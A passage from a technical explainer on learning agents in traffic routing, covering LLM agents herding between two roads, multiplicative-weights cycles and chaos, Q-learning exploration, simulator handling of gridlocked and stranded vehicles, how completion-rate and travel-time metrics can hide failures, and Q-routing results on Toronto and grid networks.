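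Without a message, the agents herded based on their own experience. In one run, the split between the two roads went from 21:29 to 29:21. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so the split became 2:48. From then on, nearly every agent changed roads every day.

The warning had the opposite effect, and the agents stopped switching roads. Most expected the others to take the recommended road, so they avoided it, and about 96 percent ended up on the other one. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 to 26 minutes if it alone had switched, but agents rarely did so, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

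Whether shared information helps depends on how agents use it. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated simple learners that usually chose the road with the lower estimated travel time. When these learners relied on their own experience, they stayed close to an even split. When they also received the previous day's travel times for both roads, they swung back and forth, with 88 percent switching on an average day. The same reports had shortened the GPT agents' trips.

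Results also varied between models. The warning lengthened trips by only about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With GPT-5.4 mini and reasoning switched on, trips averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But agents running a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even when given the tip without the warning. All the prompts told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

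People did much better. Twelve groups of 20 people played 40 rounds for a bonus that rose as their trips got shorter. Their trips averaged about 62 minutes, as they would if everyone had flipped a coin, both with yesterday's travel times and with the tip and warning. Some people consistently followed the reports and others consistently avoided them, so their choices roughly cancelled out, whereas 98 of 100 GPT agents in groups of the same size almost never followed the tip. This difference in variety could explain why people did better, but the experiment did not isolate its effect. Giving the warning to only some of the agents also helped. In groups of 20 agents, trips averaged 65 minutes when five received the warning and the rest saw yesterday's times, compared with 71 when none received it and 95 when all did.

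The researchers then mixed people and GPT agents in 24 further groups, all with the tip and warning.

| AI agents among 20 players | People's average | AI agents' average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 15 | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |

The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. This kept the group average down but mostly benefited the people themselves. They could also do little more with 15 agents in the group, because if all 15 take the same road, the average cannot fall below 70 minutes, even if all five people take the other one.

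## How agents that learn at the same time keep traffic unstable

A vehicle agent learns from travel times that depended on where the other vehicles went, but the agents in those vehicles have since changed their policies. Researchers call this kind of environment non-stationary. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) describe the true value of a route as a target that moves while the agent is learning it.

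Suppose crossing a bridge took 30 minutes when few agents used it and now takes 40 because more have switched to it. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent's estimate rises to 31 minutes after its next crossing and only about 36.5 after ten. With a higher rate, the estimate would catch up sooner, but the agent would also overreact to one bad day. Carissimo and colleagues point out that random noise calls for a low rate and a moving target for a high one, and that traffic made up of other learners has both.

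An agent's estimates for routes it does not take become outdated. If it last tried the tunnel on a day when everyone else did, it will keep avoiding the tunnel until a random trial corrects the estimate.

### Two roads and one learning rule

Most of the theory uses a learning rule called multiplicative weights. An agent keeps a probability of taking each road. After each day it multiplies each probability by e^(−ηc), where c is that day's delay on the road and η is the learning rate, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Unlike the Q-learners above, it needs the delay on both roads, including the one it did not take.

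Let N vehicles choose between two identical roads whose delay equals the number of vehicles on them. If all agents start with the same probability x of taking road 1, then x is also the share of traffic there, and the delays are Nx and N(1 − x). The odds of taking road 1 change overnight to

x′/(1 − x′) = x/(1 − x) · e^(−u(2x − 1))

where u = ηN, the learning rate times demand. In other words, the logarithm of the odds falls by u(2x − 1) each day. The equilibrium is an even split, which is also the optimum. Starting from a 60:40 split, a low and a high value of u give very different results:

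| Day | Share on road 1 if u = 2 | Share on road 1 if u = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 31% |
| 3 | 50% | 81% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 50% | 93% |
| 6 | 50% | 7% |

With u = 6, road 1 then carries 93 percent of the traffic one day and 7 percent the next, and this cycle repeats forever. Each agent responds sensibly to the previous day's delays, but the traffic keeps swinging because they all respond at once.

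To find where the behavior changes, let the share be 1/2 + d, with d small. The log-odds are then about 4d, and the daily correction is 2ud. The next day's log-odds are 4d − 2ud, so the deviation becomes

d′ = (1 − u/2) · d

The deviation from an even split shrinks if 1 − u/2 lies between −1 and 1, which means u must be below 4. When u is at most 2, traffic approaches the even split from one side. When u is between 2 and 4, traffic overshoots, but by less each day. Around 4, a 60:40 split becomes roughly 40:60 the next day, and above 4 the swings grow until they reach a steady cycle.

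Because u is a product, more traffic has the same effect as faster learning. If demand doubles and raises u from 3 to 6, agents that used to settle will start to swing even though their software hasn't changed.

In the model, stability also depends on how many agents learn at the same time. If only a randomly chosen half of the agents update each day, the correction is half as large, and a small imbalance dies out as long as u is below 8. The same limit applies if half the vehicles never learn and always split evenly.

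### Cycles and chaos

Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, proved that even two agents can cycle. Their agents choose between two identical roads, where the delay on a road is half the number of vehicles on it. Each agent calculates the expected delay from the other's probabilities and multiplies a road's probability by e^(−10) for each unit of delay. When both agents start with the same probabilities, almost every starting point other than the equilibrium leads to a two-day cycle. In the two-road model, this learning rate corresponds to u = 5, which is only a little above the threshold, although the rate looks extreme.

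*The route to chaos in routing games* extends the result to a continuum of drivers, each a negligible part of the traffic. The drivers all use multiplicative weights with the same fixed learning rate, and they know the delays on both roads. Delay is proportional to load. If the roads are identical and u is at most 4, traffic settles from any starting split that uses both roads. Above 4, all but a countable set of starting points lead to a two-day cycle. As u increases further, the cycle approaches one in which all drivers take the same road one day and the other road the next, which doubles the average trip time of an even split.

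If the roads differ, the equilibrium share on road 1 is some number b other than one half. It then becomes unstable when

(α + β) · u > 2 / (b(1 − b))

where α and β are the delays that one vehicle adds on each road. (With α = β = 1, this gives u > 4 again.) Beyond the threshold come two-day cycles, then four-day cycles and, once demand is high enough, chaos. There is then an uncountable set of starting splits such that any two of them lead to traffic patterns that come arbitrarily close and move apart again, over and over. No randomness is involved. A forecaster who measured today's split with a tiny error could still be badly wrong about a day next month.

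The set of chaotic starting points can be uncountable and still make up a negligible share of all possible starts, so the theorem doesn't show that chaos is typical. At some demand levels, almost every start may lead to a regular cycle, though traffic that cycles doesn't settle either.

In both the cycles and the chaos, the long-run average share on each road is exactly the equilibrium share. The cycle between 93 and 7 percent averages 50, so a planner who looked only at monthly traffic counts would see a perfect equilibrium, even though the average trip is about 74 percent longer than with an even split. A driver who took road 1 every day would avoid this extra time on average, because that road is nearly empty every other day. The learners therefore do worse than the best single route, and guarantees for learners that do at least as well as that route do not apply here.

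The same paper covers networks with more routes, steeper delay curves, agents with different learning rates and finite numbers of vehicles. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) extended the chaos result to a larger family of learning rules, follow-the-regularized-leader. Such an agent chooses the mix of routes that minimizes the sum of the total delay it would have had so far and a penalty that keeps it from committing fully to one route. Multiplicative weights is the case with one particular penalty. The proof assumes a continuum of agents, two roads with linear delays, a fixed learning rate, and a penalty that treats both roads alike and becomes steep near the extremes. Under these assumptions, enough traffic leads to chaos unless the roads are identical. The researchers also found games in which a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist, so whether traffic settles can depend on where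 it starts.

Letting agents adjust their own learning rates does not reliably stabilize traffic. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that choose between two roads, learning in large steps when the roads have performed about equally well and in smaller steps when one has been clearly better. Their behavior could still become chaotic because the steps never shrank to zero.

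The other approach is to let agents forget. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) shows that giving less weight to older outcomes can replace chaos with predictable behavior. However, a later version of the paper, *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* (2023), shows that agents who respond strongly enough to delays destabilize traffic no matter how quickly they forget.

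### Why slower learning settles

Rosenthal's sum for congestion games, known as the potential, should guide learners toward equilibrium, since it falls whenever one vehicle moves to a faster route. In the two-road model it is about

N² · (x² + (1 − x)²) / 2

With u = 6, it starts at 0.26N² on the first day, just above its minimum of 0.25N², then rises to 0.29N², 0.35N², 0.42N² and 0.44N². The agents are like a walker heading downhill whose strides are so long that each one ends higher on the opposite slope. With short enough strides, the walker would reach the bottom.

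Several proofs show that this works. In *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009) proved that in almost all congestion games with a finite number of players, multiplicative weights leads to a pure equilibrium, in which each agent takes the same route every day instead of picking at random. Palaiopanos and colleagues note that the result requires a sufficiently low learning rate.

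Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2014), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, let the learning rate shrink over time. Their result covers a continuum of players on any network where delays never fall as traffic increases and have no sudden jumps. The learning rates must approach zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, since otherwise agents could stop learning before they reached equilibrium. For a broad class of learners, the average traffic pattern then approaches equilibrium, and so does the actual pattern on all but a vanishing share of days, with later days counting less. For multiplicative weights with suitable rates, the daily pattern itself converges. This is a much stronger result than in the chaotic case, where the average matches the equilibrium but traffic on any given day may be far from it.

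Convergence can still take a long time. If the learning rate on day t is proportional to 1/√t and u starts at 40, u drops below 4 only after day 100, and small imbalances keep growing until then. With twice the traffic, this takes 400 days. If demand keeps growing, even shrinking learning rates may never bring stability, according to *The route to chaos in routing games*. Even when learning does converge, it can be slow. *Fast Routing under Uncertainty* (Vu, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos, 2021) gives a rate of 1/√T for multiplicative weights when travel times also fluctuate for outside reasons, so halving the remaining error takes about four times as many days.

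Palaiopanos and colleagues found a version that converges without a shrinking learning rate. The agents multiply a road's probability by 1 − εc, where c is the delay, instead of by (1 − ε)^c. The two factors are almost equal when ε is small, but the rule with 1 − εc converges in every congestion game, even if agents have different learning rates, as long as that factor stays positive.

This condition is restrictive because it ties the learning rate to the worst possible delay. In the two-road model, that delay is N, so ε must be below 1/N. Near an even split, the largest permitted correction then corresponds to u = 2, half the threshold. If demand doubles, the permitted learning rate halves. The rule is safe because it prevents the strong reactions that cause cycles, but whoever sets the rate has to know the worst possible delay.

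### Which case real learners resemble

The theorems are compatible because small or shrinking steps lead to equilibrium, while large fixed steps lead to cycles or chaos. Practical routing agents usually have a reason to keep their steps fixed. Roadworks, new housing and school holidays change traffic, and an agent whose learning rate has shrunk almost to zero would barely adapt. Carissimo and colleagues make the same argument for constant learning and exploration rates in networks whose conditions may change.

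Real learners resemble the agents in the chaos theorems in that respect, but differ in others. Most vehicle agents see only their own travel time, they have had different experiences, and a city offers more than two routes. These differences should weaken the agents' tendency to switch routes together, which drives the two-day cycle, so u = 4 should not be treated as a threshold for an actual city.

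Evidence from other kinds of learners suggests that traffic can fluctuate without multiplicative weights. The language-model agents in the herding experiment ended up alternating between two roads in much the same two-day cycle. People's route choices also fluctuate, though less. *Effects of Network Structure on the Performance of a Modeled Traffic Network* (Fujino and Chen, 2017) cites a laboratory experiment by Reinhard Selten and colleagues in which volunteers repeatedly chose between two routes. The average number on each route came close to equilibrium, but the daily numbers fluctuated until the end of the experiment.

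Fujino and Chen simulated 100 drivers on a ring road with a central hub that could handle 80 of them. Each driver had eight rules of thumb, such as "avoid the hub if it was congested yesterday", and followed whichever had the best record. At equilibrium the hub never becomes congested, and the simulated drivers kept it clear as long as it had nine or fewer links to the ring. With ten or more, the shortcut through the hub appealed to more drivers than the hub could handle, and they repeatedly overloaded it. Drivers who remembered only the last two days produced larger swings in hub traffic than drivers who chose at random. A longer memory reduced both congestion and swings.

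### What random trials do

Agents have to explore by sometimes choosing a route at random, or they would never find out that a road has improved. On real streets, this exploration affects people's actual trips. If 10,000 vehicle agents choose at random 5 percent of the time, 500 vehicles a day follow a random route. If intersection agents direct the traffic instead, each choosing at random 5 percent of the time, a vehicle that passes ten junctions has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one random instruction. Exploration also interferes with other agents' learning, because they cannot distinguish a lasting change in a road's speed from a slowdown caused by several vehicles trying it that morning.

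Yet exploration can also move traffic away from a bad equilibrium. Carissimo and colleagues simulated 100 Q-learners on a Braess network, which has two outer routes and a middle route that each agent has an incentive to take. The agents chose routes for 100,000 rounds, exploring 1 percent of the time. At equilibrium, all agents take the middle route and each trip takes 2 units of time. If half the agents took each outer route, each trip would take 1.5.

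The agents didn't stay at the equilibrium. Travel times repeatedly dropped toward the optimum and then slowly rose again. The delays on the network partly explain this. When everyone takes the middle route, an outer route also has a travel time of 2, so an agent can try it without a longer trip. As more agents leave the middle route, trips become faster, but the agents that left keep their old estimate of 2 for it. They return gradually, after random trials show that the middle route is now even faster than the outer routes, and trips slow down again.

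Stale estimates, which were a nuisance in the bridge example, therefore helped everyone here. When the researchers gave agents equally fast feedback on the routes they had not taken, the cycles disappeared and travel times got worse. Average travel times were lowest when all agents had a high learning rate, around 0.6 to 0.8. With a rate of 0.01, the cycles were much longer and the benefit was smaller.

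*Counter-Intuitive Effects of Q-Learning Exploration in a Congestion Dilemma* (Carissimo, 2024), an earlier study by the same lead researcher, found the most cooperative behavior at an exploration rate of 1 percent. But the benefit of exploration depends heavily on the network. On a Braess network, almost any departure from equilibrium shortens the average trip. Even if all 100 agents ignored travel times and picked one of the three routes at random every day, the average travel time would be about 1.56, close to the optimum. On two identical roads, every departure lengthens the average trip because the equilibrium is already the best pattern.

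The arrangement is also fragile, because when every other agent has a learning rate of 0.6, a designer can get faster trips for one agent by setting its rate to about 0.01. Carissimo and colleagues found no shared setting that a designer would keep if free to change it alone, and when designers chose separately, little of the gain over equilibrium remained. Differences in learning also affect who benefits from a new road. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos gave commuters different learning rates to represent unequal access to information, and found that these differences add to the inequality the network itself causes.

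Exploration can make traffic more stable if agents explore in a different way. In *The impact of exploration on convergence and performance of multi-agent Q-learning dynamics*, Hussain, Belardinelli and Paccagnan analyzed a smooth form of Q-learning, in which an agent chooses better options more often but never exclusively. They proved that exploration brings such agents close to an equilibrium in any network game, a class in which each player interacts with its neighbors. An agent that always spreads its choices reacts less sharply to a small difference between two roads, much as if it had a lower learning rate, but it also keeps using the slower road some of the time.

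### From an overshoot to a standstill

In these learning models, as in the steady-state models of route choice, roads never fill up, so the models can produce traffic that never settles but not gridlock.

Swings in route choice can overfill a road even when average demand is far below its capacity. Suppose 1,000 vehicles travel in the morning peak, and each of the two roads can serve 700 of them in that time and hold another 100 in a queue. Average demand is then 500 vehicles per road. With u = 6, the 600 vehicles on road 1 on the first day fit, as do the 689 on road 2 on the second. On the third day, about 813 choose road 1, and the queue reaches the junction behind it. On the fourth, about 908 choose road 2, which is also more than it can take.

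This spillback can end in gridlock if the queue closes a loop of full roads. It also changes what the agents learn. Vehicles bound for the nearly empty road get held up in the queue too, so their agents record a slow trip for that road. This shrinks the difference in travel times that should have drawn traffic to it.

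## How unfinished trips appear in evaluation, or are hidden

A vehicle caught in a spreading queue may still be on the road when the simulation ends. Studies count such vehicles in different ways, and the counting method can determine which routing method looks best.

### Completion rate and average travel time

If N vehicles enter the simulation and M of them arrive before it ends, the two basic measures are

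completion rate = M / N

average travel time = (1/M) · Σ (arrival time − departure time)

where the sum covers only the M vehicles that arrived. Arasteh and colleagues use both. Research on traffic lights follows the same convention: *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (2022) defines average travel time over completed trips and counts completed trips separately. The definition is easy to misread. *A GPU-accelerated Large-scale Simulator for Transportation System Optimization Benchmarking* (2024) describes the measure as an average over "all vehicles", but the function that computes it covers only finished ones. Some studies leave out the completion rate altogether, and it is not among the metrics of the benchmark by Akman and colleagues.

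The flaw in the average is that the router affects which trips it includes. Suppose 1,000 vehicles all start at once and the simulation stops after 2,000 seconds. Policy A brings every vehicle home, in 300 seconds on average. Policy B brings 400 home in an average of 180 seconds and strands the other 600. Averaged over arrivals, B looks 40 percent faster. If each stranded vehicle counts as 2,000 seconds, the time it had spent by the end, B's average is

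(400 · 180 + 600 · 2,000) / 1,000 = 1,272 seconds

or more than four times A's.

This is a survivorship error, because the trips that finish tend to be short ones and ones that avoided the crowded roads. It can also make an improvement look like a decline. If a better version of B allowed one more vehicle to arrive, after 1,900 seconds, the average over arrivals would rise from 180 to 184 seconds. An experimenter who chose between versions of a learned router by lowest average would then keep the worse one.

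### Ways to count a stranded vehicle

| Convention | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over arrivals only | 300 s | 180 s |
| Infinite time if any vehicle is stranded | 300 s | ∞ |
| Time elapsed when the simulation stops | 300 s | 1,272 s |
| Penalty of 4,000 s per stranded vehicle | 300 s | 2,472 s |
| Run until everyone arrives | 300 s | no result if the jam is permanent |
| Average over arrivals, with completion rate | 300 s, 100% | 180 s, 40% |

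Reporting an infinite average travel time whenever a vehicle is stranded makes failure hard to miss, but it gives a router that strands one vehicle in 1,000 the same score as one that strands 600. An infinite average also contradicts any definition that counts only completed trips. Arasteh and colleagues report an infinite time for the failed Toronto router, although their formula gives a finite number if any vehicle arrives and is undefined (zero divided by zero) if none do.

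Elapsed time is a lower bound on how long a stranded trip would have taken. It also depends on when the simulation stops. With a limit of 4,000 seconds, the same permanent jam would give B an average of 2,472 seconds. Vehicles that depart late and get stuck pull the average down, since one that sets out 50 seconds before the end adds only 50 seconds.

With a fixed penalty for each unfinished trip, the departure time no longer matters, but the size of the penalty is arbitrary and can decide the ranking. Suppose Policy C gets 99 percent of vehicles to their destinations in 250 seconds. It ranks above Policy A only if the penalty is below 5,250 seconds.

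A simulation meant to run until every vehicle arrives needs a stopping rule in case some never do. Rickert and Nagel stopped theirs once vehicles had completed 99 percent of the planned trips or the network had gridlocked, but most of their graphs cover only vehicles that arrived within the first half hour.

Reporting the completion rate beside the average time hides the least. I expect few readers would prefer B after seeing that its average time was 180 seconds and only 40 percent of its trips finished.

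 The two numbers give no ranking, though, when one router is faster and the other completes more trips.

Aharoni (2026), in *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control*, uses a form of elapsed time that keeps every vehicle in the account. The study compares traffic-light settings in a simulation of central Tel Aviv and measures

Y = (1/N) ∫ [ road(t) + entry(t) + lost(t) ] dt

over one hour. Here N is the number of trips that were due to start in that hour. The other terms count the vehicles on the road at time t, those waiting to enter it, and those that the simulator has removed or that have given up waiting. At the highest demand, the worst setting scored 3,846 seconds per trip. That is more than the 3,600 seconds in the hour, because the measure also includes the backlog from a nine-hour warm-up.

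### How simulators break up gridlock

When a vehicle meets SUMO's 300-second test for gridlock, the simulator "teleports" it to the next road on its route if there is room. Otherwise, SUMO takes the vehicle off the network and moves it virtually along its route at the average speed of each road. After each road, SUMO tries to put the vehicle back. A vehicle that reaches the end of its route this way leaves the simulation.

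In the earlier example of 56 cars locked around a city block, teleporting one front car opens a space, and the loop can start moving again. A complete lock might therefore last five minutes and show up in the results only as somewhat longer trips. If the surrounding streets are also full, traffic moves only as fast as cars are teleported, which is about 12 cars an hour for a lane that loses its front car every 300 seconds. In both cases, a high completion rate in SUMO may be partly due to teleporting.

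Setting the threshold to a negative number turns teleporting off. A user who had done this ended up with a closed loop of full roads, according to a reply in *The varied phenomenon of my own simulation problem*, a thread on SUMO's mailing list. The reply says that teleporting usually resolves such deadlocks, whereas on real roads only detours by vehicles at the edge of the jam can resolve them. Another thread, *Are the data contains "Teleporting Vehicle" Trust-able?*, offers a rule of thumb from a simulation of Berlin that teleporting is not a concern if it affects fewer than 1 in 250 vehicles, or fewer than four in the 1,000-vehicle example. A better test, also suggested in that thread, is to change the threshold and see whether the results change.

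MATSim, another open-source traffic simulator, intervenes much sooner. Under the default settings in *QSimConfigGroup.java*, it forces a front vehicle that has been stuck for 10 seconds onto the next road. Users can have it remove stuck vehicles instead. By default, MATSim does not log the forced moves, so gridlock can form and dissolve without leaving a record.

The limit can also affect traffic that is merely slow. Mersini and Ziemke (2025) note that large MATSim simulations usually include only a sample of the population and scale road capacities down to match, but users usually leave the stuck time unchanged. A road that releases 900 vehicles an hour releases one every 4 seconds. In a 10 percent sample it releases one every 40 seconds, so a vehicle waiting to enter a full road could count as stuck long before a space was due to open.

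Aimsun, a commercial simulator, has an option that makes blocked vehicles jump to the next section of road and another that deletes vehicles that cannot reach their destination. In the Tel Aviv simulation, Aharoni removed any vehicle that had stood still for 400 seconds. Under the worst setting, this happened 249 times in an hour in which about 876 trips were due to start. The measure Y still penalizes these removals, but better accounting cannot undo their effect on traffic, because they free road space for the remaining vehicles. The number of vehicles on the road can then stay steady while many trips go unserved.

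### Vehicles that never get onto the road

When a road is too full for a new vehicle, SUMO keeps the vehicle in a queue outside the network and tries again later. A cap on the number of vehicles in the network can also delay entry. SUMO measures trip duration from when the vehicle gets onto the road and records the wait separately as departure delay. A driver who waits 20 minutes to enter and then drives for five therefore has a trip duration of five minutes.

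Experimenters can also set a maximum wait, after which SUMO discards the vehicle. According to a to-do note in SUMO's code documentation, this deletion is "not reported anywhere".

Vehicles that do enter can also be missing from the results. According to SUMO's *TripInfo* page, the trip file gets an entry only when a vehicle arrives, unless the user turns on the option to include unfinished trips. Entries for unfinished trips show an arrival time of −1, which means that the vehicle was still driving when the simulation ended, according to *Tripinfo output* (2018), a mailing-list exchange.

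For a fair comparison between runs that stop at a fixed time, SUMO's documentation recommends adding up driving time and waiting time for all vehicles, including those that never got in:

total time = inserted · (average duration + average departure delay) + waiting · (average wait so far)

Suppose that of 1,000 vehicles, 700 entered the network after an average wait of 100 seconds and spent an average of 400 seconds on the road, while 300 are still waiting to enter after 1,500 seconds. Waiting and road time total 800,000 seconds, or 800 per vehicle, which is twice the average time on the road for the vehicles that entered.

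A control method can benefit from this gap even if its designer didn't intend it to. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, note that traffic lights set to minimize the measured queues may hold vehicles farther back, where no detector counts them. In their simulations, adding a measurement of those hidden queues changed how many of the scheduled vehicles entered the network. They report a 13 percent cut in travel time against a rival method with the same measurement. They also report that nearly as many vehicles entered, which matters because keeping vehicles out could otherwise have produced the gain.

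### Time limits and caps on traffic

A short time limit lowers the completion rate but makes the average trip time of the vehicles that arrive look better. Suppose all vehicles start at once and their trip times are spread evenly between 100 and 500 seconds. With a limit of 2,000 seconds, the completion rate is 100 percent and the average is 300 seconds. With a limit of 300 seconds, the same traffic has a completion rate of 50 percent and an average of 200 seconds.

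Vehicles that set out near the end of a run cannot finish, however good the router is. If vehicles depart evenly throughout a 2,000-second run and each trip takes 300 seconds, 15 percent are still driving at the end, even in free-flowing traffic. The share is 10 percent in a 3,000-second run. Arasteh and colleagues used runs of 2,000 steps for one method and 3,000 for another, and reported full completion for both. Presumably they stopped adding vehicles early enough for the last ones to arrive.

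When a study caps the number of vehicles in the network, the completion rate can depend heavily on whether the study divides arrivals by planned trips or by vehicles that entered. Suppose it plans 5,000 trips with a cap of 1,000 vehicles, and the network locks after 500 arrivals. The 1,000 stuck vehicles fill the cap, so no more can enter. The 500 arrivals are 33 percent of the 1,500 vehicles that entered but 10 percent of the planned trips. Arasteh and colleagues divide by the number of vehicles that entered.

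A cap on the number of vehicles can also keep a network below the density at which it would gridlock. Arasteh and colleagues allowed at most 200 vehicles on a grid of 98 roads, 1,000 on a Toronto network of 333 roads, and 2,000 on a Manhattan network of 1,184. These caps allow an average of about 2, 3 and 1.7 vehicles per road, so even if every trip finishes, that is weak evidence that trips would finish on busier streets.

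### Telling a loop from gridlock

A vehicle may miss the time limit because its route goes in circles, a few vehicles block one another at a single junction, the whole network is gridlocked, or it is just running late. Each missed trip lowers the completion rate by the same amount, whatever the cause. Under the formal definition used by Arasteh and colleagues, every trip has a deadline, and a vehicle counts as failed if it requests directions after that deadline, even if it is one junction from its destination.

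SUMO can record enough to distinguish the causes of unfinished trips. The trip file gives how far each vehicle drove, how long it stood still and how many times it changed route. With the right options, SUMO's route file also lists when each vehicle left each road, even for vehicles that never arrived.

| Cause | Time at a standstill | Distance driven | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing loop | may be short | keeps growing | the same roads recur in the route |
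| Local deadlock | long for a few vehicles | stops growing for them | other vehicles keep arriving |
| Gridlock | long for many vehicles | stops growing for many | arrivals collapse; full roads form a closed loop |
| Late arrival | varies | keeps growing | the vehicle arrives in a longer run |

These readings could help determine whether loops or gridlock caused the Toronto failure, because circling vehicles drive too far while gridlocked vehicles stand still. Both can occur in the same run, since circling vehicles also take up road space.

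Teleport counts are less conclusive. SUMO sorts teleports by reason, and "jam" means the next road had no space, which happens in ordinary spillback as well as in gridlock. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can start with one blocked vehicle, find the full road it is waiting to enter, and repeat the step with the front vehicle on that road. If the chain returns to a road already visited, the roads form a locked loop. If it ends at a red light or a crash, the queue should clear once the light changes or the crash is gone. This check works best with teleporting off, because teleporting breaks up the loops.

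### Failure rates in multi-agent pathfinding

Researchers in multi-agent pathfinding, which plans collision-free routes for agents such as warehouse robots, have a stricter definition of failure. Fejziaj, Hassona and Marszalek (2026), in *On dynamic multi-agent pathfinding methods*, tested six planning algorithms on eight grid maps where obstacles appeared and disappeared and agents could see only nearby changes. They counted a whole run as a failure if even one agent missed its goal within 500 steps. Each algorithm had 800 runs for each number of agents from one to ten. (None of the algorithms learns from experience.)

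| Algorithm | Average failure rate | Failures, 1 agent | Failures, 10 agents | Average cost, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHCA* | 9% | 2.3% | 17% | 389 steps |
| Space-Time A* | 11% | 3.0% | 20% | 392 steps |
| Dijkstra | 13% | 2.9% | 24% | 408 steps |
| D* Lite | 20% | 2.5% | 41% | 386 steps |
| M* | 20% | 3.8% | 33% | 373 steps |
| A** (18 variants) | 21% | 2.5–6.3% | 30–42% | 375–408 steps |

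The cost is the total number of steps that all ten agents needed, averaged over successful runs only. M* has the lowest average even though it failed in a third of its runs. WHCA* averaged 4 percent more steps and failed about half as often. Some of M*'s advantage may come from excluding the hard runs it failed, the same survivorship error as in traffic.

These failure rates are not comparable with a completion rate for vehicles. WHCA* failed 136 runs with ten agents, but if exactly one agent was missing in each, 98.3 percent of the agents arrived. The strict rule also makes failures more common as agents are added, even if the agents never interfere with one another. If each of ten agents independently had WHCA*'s single-agent failure rate of 2.3 percent, about 20 percent of runs would fail, compared with the actual 17 percent. For M*, the same calculation gives 32 percent, compared with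 the actual 33 percent.

D* Lite differs, with an expected failure rate of 22 percent and an observed rate of 41 percent. Fejziaj and colleagues explain that it may report a route as impossible when other agents have reserved all the neighboring squares, even if waiting a few steps would be enough. Their failure rate combines these planning errors with true deadlocks and planner timeouts, so it doesn't measure how often agents blocked one another.

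## Experiments in which learned routing left vehicles stranded

The best-documented failure of this kind is Q-routing on the Toronto network. It failed there in two studies with the same lead researcher. The failure was attributed to routes that went in circles in one study and to gridlock in the other. Q-routing was designed for data networks, where it worked well, but its update rule can send a vehicle in circles.

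### Q-routing on data networks

Boyan and Littman, in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, gave each node x of a data network a table of estimates. The entry Q_x(d, y) is the time a packet bound for d will need if x hands it to the neighboring node y, including the wait in x's own queue. When x sends the packet, y immediately reports its best estimate for the rest of the trip:

t = min Q_y(d, z), taken over all neighbors z of y

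Node x then corrects its own entry:

Q_x(d, y) ← Q_x(d, y) + η [ q + s + t − Q_x(d, y) ]

Here q is the time the packet spent in x's queue, s is the transmission time to y, and η is the learning rate, usually 0.5 in the experiments. This is the Q-learning rule with γ = 1 and times in place of negative rewards, so the node picks the exit with the smallest entry.

No node needs a map of the network, because each uses its neighbors' estimates, which are based in turn on those of their own neighbors. Boyan and Littman describe the method as a version of the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm that updates one entry at a time while packets are moving and measures distance in delivery time.

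Q-routing could carry more traffic than fixed shortest paths on all three kinds of network tested. The detailed results are for an irregular grid of 36 nodes. Of the 1,260 possible routes between pairs of nodes, shortest-path routing sent about 570 through each of two central nodes, which became congested when traffic was heavy. Q-routing learned to send some packets the long way, across the top of the grid. It also broke down, but only at a considerably higher load.

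Q-routing adapted more slowly when a route improved than when it worsened. When Boyan and Littman raised the load, it quickly found ways around the new bottlenecks, but when they lowered the load, it never fully returned to the shortest paths. A node updates its estimate only for the exit it uses, so an exit whose estimated delivery time is too high stays unused. Trying exits at random would correct this, but Boyan and Littman warn that packets sent the wrong way lengthen the queues for all traffic.

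They instead tried a variant called "full echo", in which a node requests current estimates from all its neighbors before each decision. In light traffic this matched shortest-path routing. In heavy traffic the nodes kept switching most of the cross-network traffic between the top and the center, much like the herding between two bridges, and delivery took longer than with ordinary Q-routing.

### The Toronto and grid tests

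For cars, Arasteh and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks and put an agent at each of the 52 Toronto junctions. Their own method, Adaptive Navigation, also uses junction agents, but its agents see which of their outgoing roads are congested. In two of its three versions, they also receive traffic information from other junctions.

According to Arasteh, the 2022 test consisted of 2,000 trips with random origins and destinations, plus 200 between a few fixed pairs. The simulation also slowed some roads at random at regular intervals. Each run was meant to last until every vehicle had arrived, and the results are averages over five runs. In 2025, Arasteh and colleagues used only random trips and did 50 runs of 2,000 time steps each.

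| Average travel time in seconds | Toronto 2022 | Toronto 2025 | Grid 2022 | Grid 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Navigation, own junction only | 477.6 | 205.8 | 143.7 | 97.4 |
| Adaptive Navigation, with neighboring junctions | 476.4 | 201.5 | 138.4 | 96.8 |
| Adaptive Navigation, up to two junctions away | 479.3 | 202.8 | 145.4 | 98.3 |
| Q-routing | ∞ | ∞ | 159.6 | 115.3 |
| Shortest path | 551.7 | 230.4 | 173.4 | 130.4 |
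| Shortest path with rerouting | 475.6 | 221.2 | 205.1 | 134.8 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because the traffic and the shortest-path settings differed between years. The infinity sign means at least one vehicle never arrived.

On the grid, Q-routing delivered every vehicle. In 2025 its average trip was 12 percent shorter than with fixed shortest paths and 14 percent shorter than with shortest-path rerouting. The agents had evidently learned something useful about traffic, so the Toronto failure can't be explained by saying that Q-routing never works for cars.

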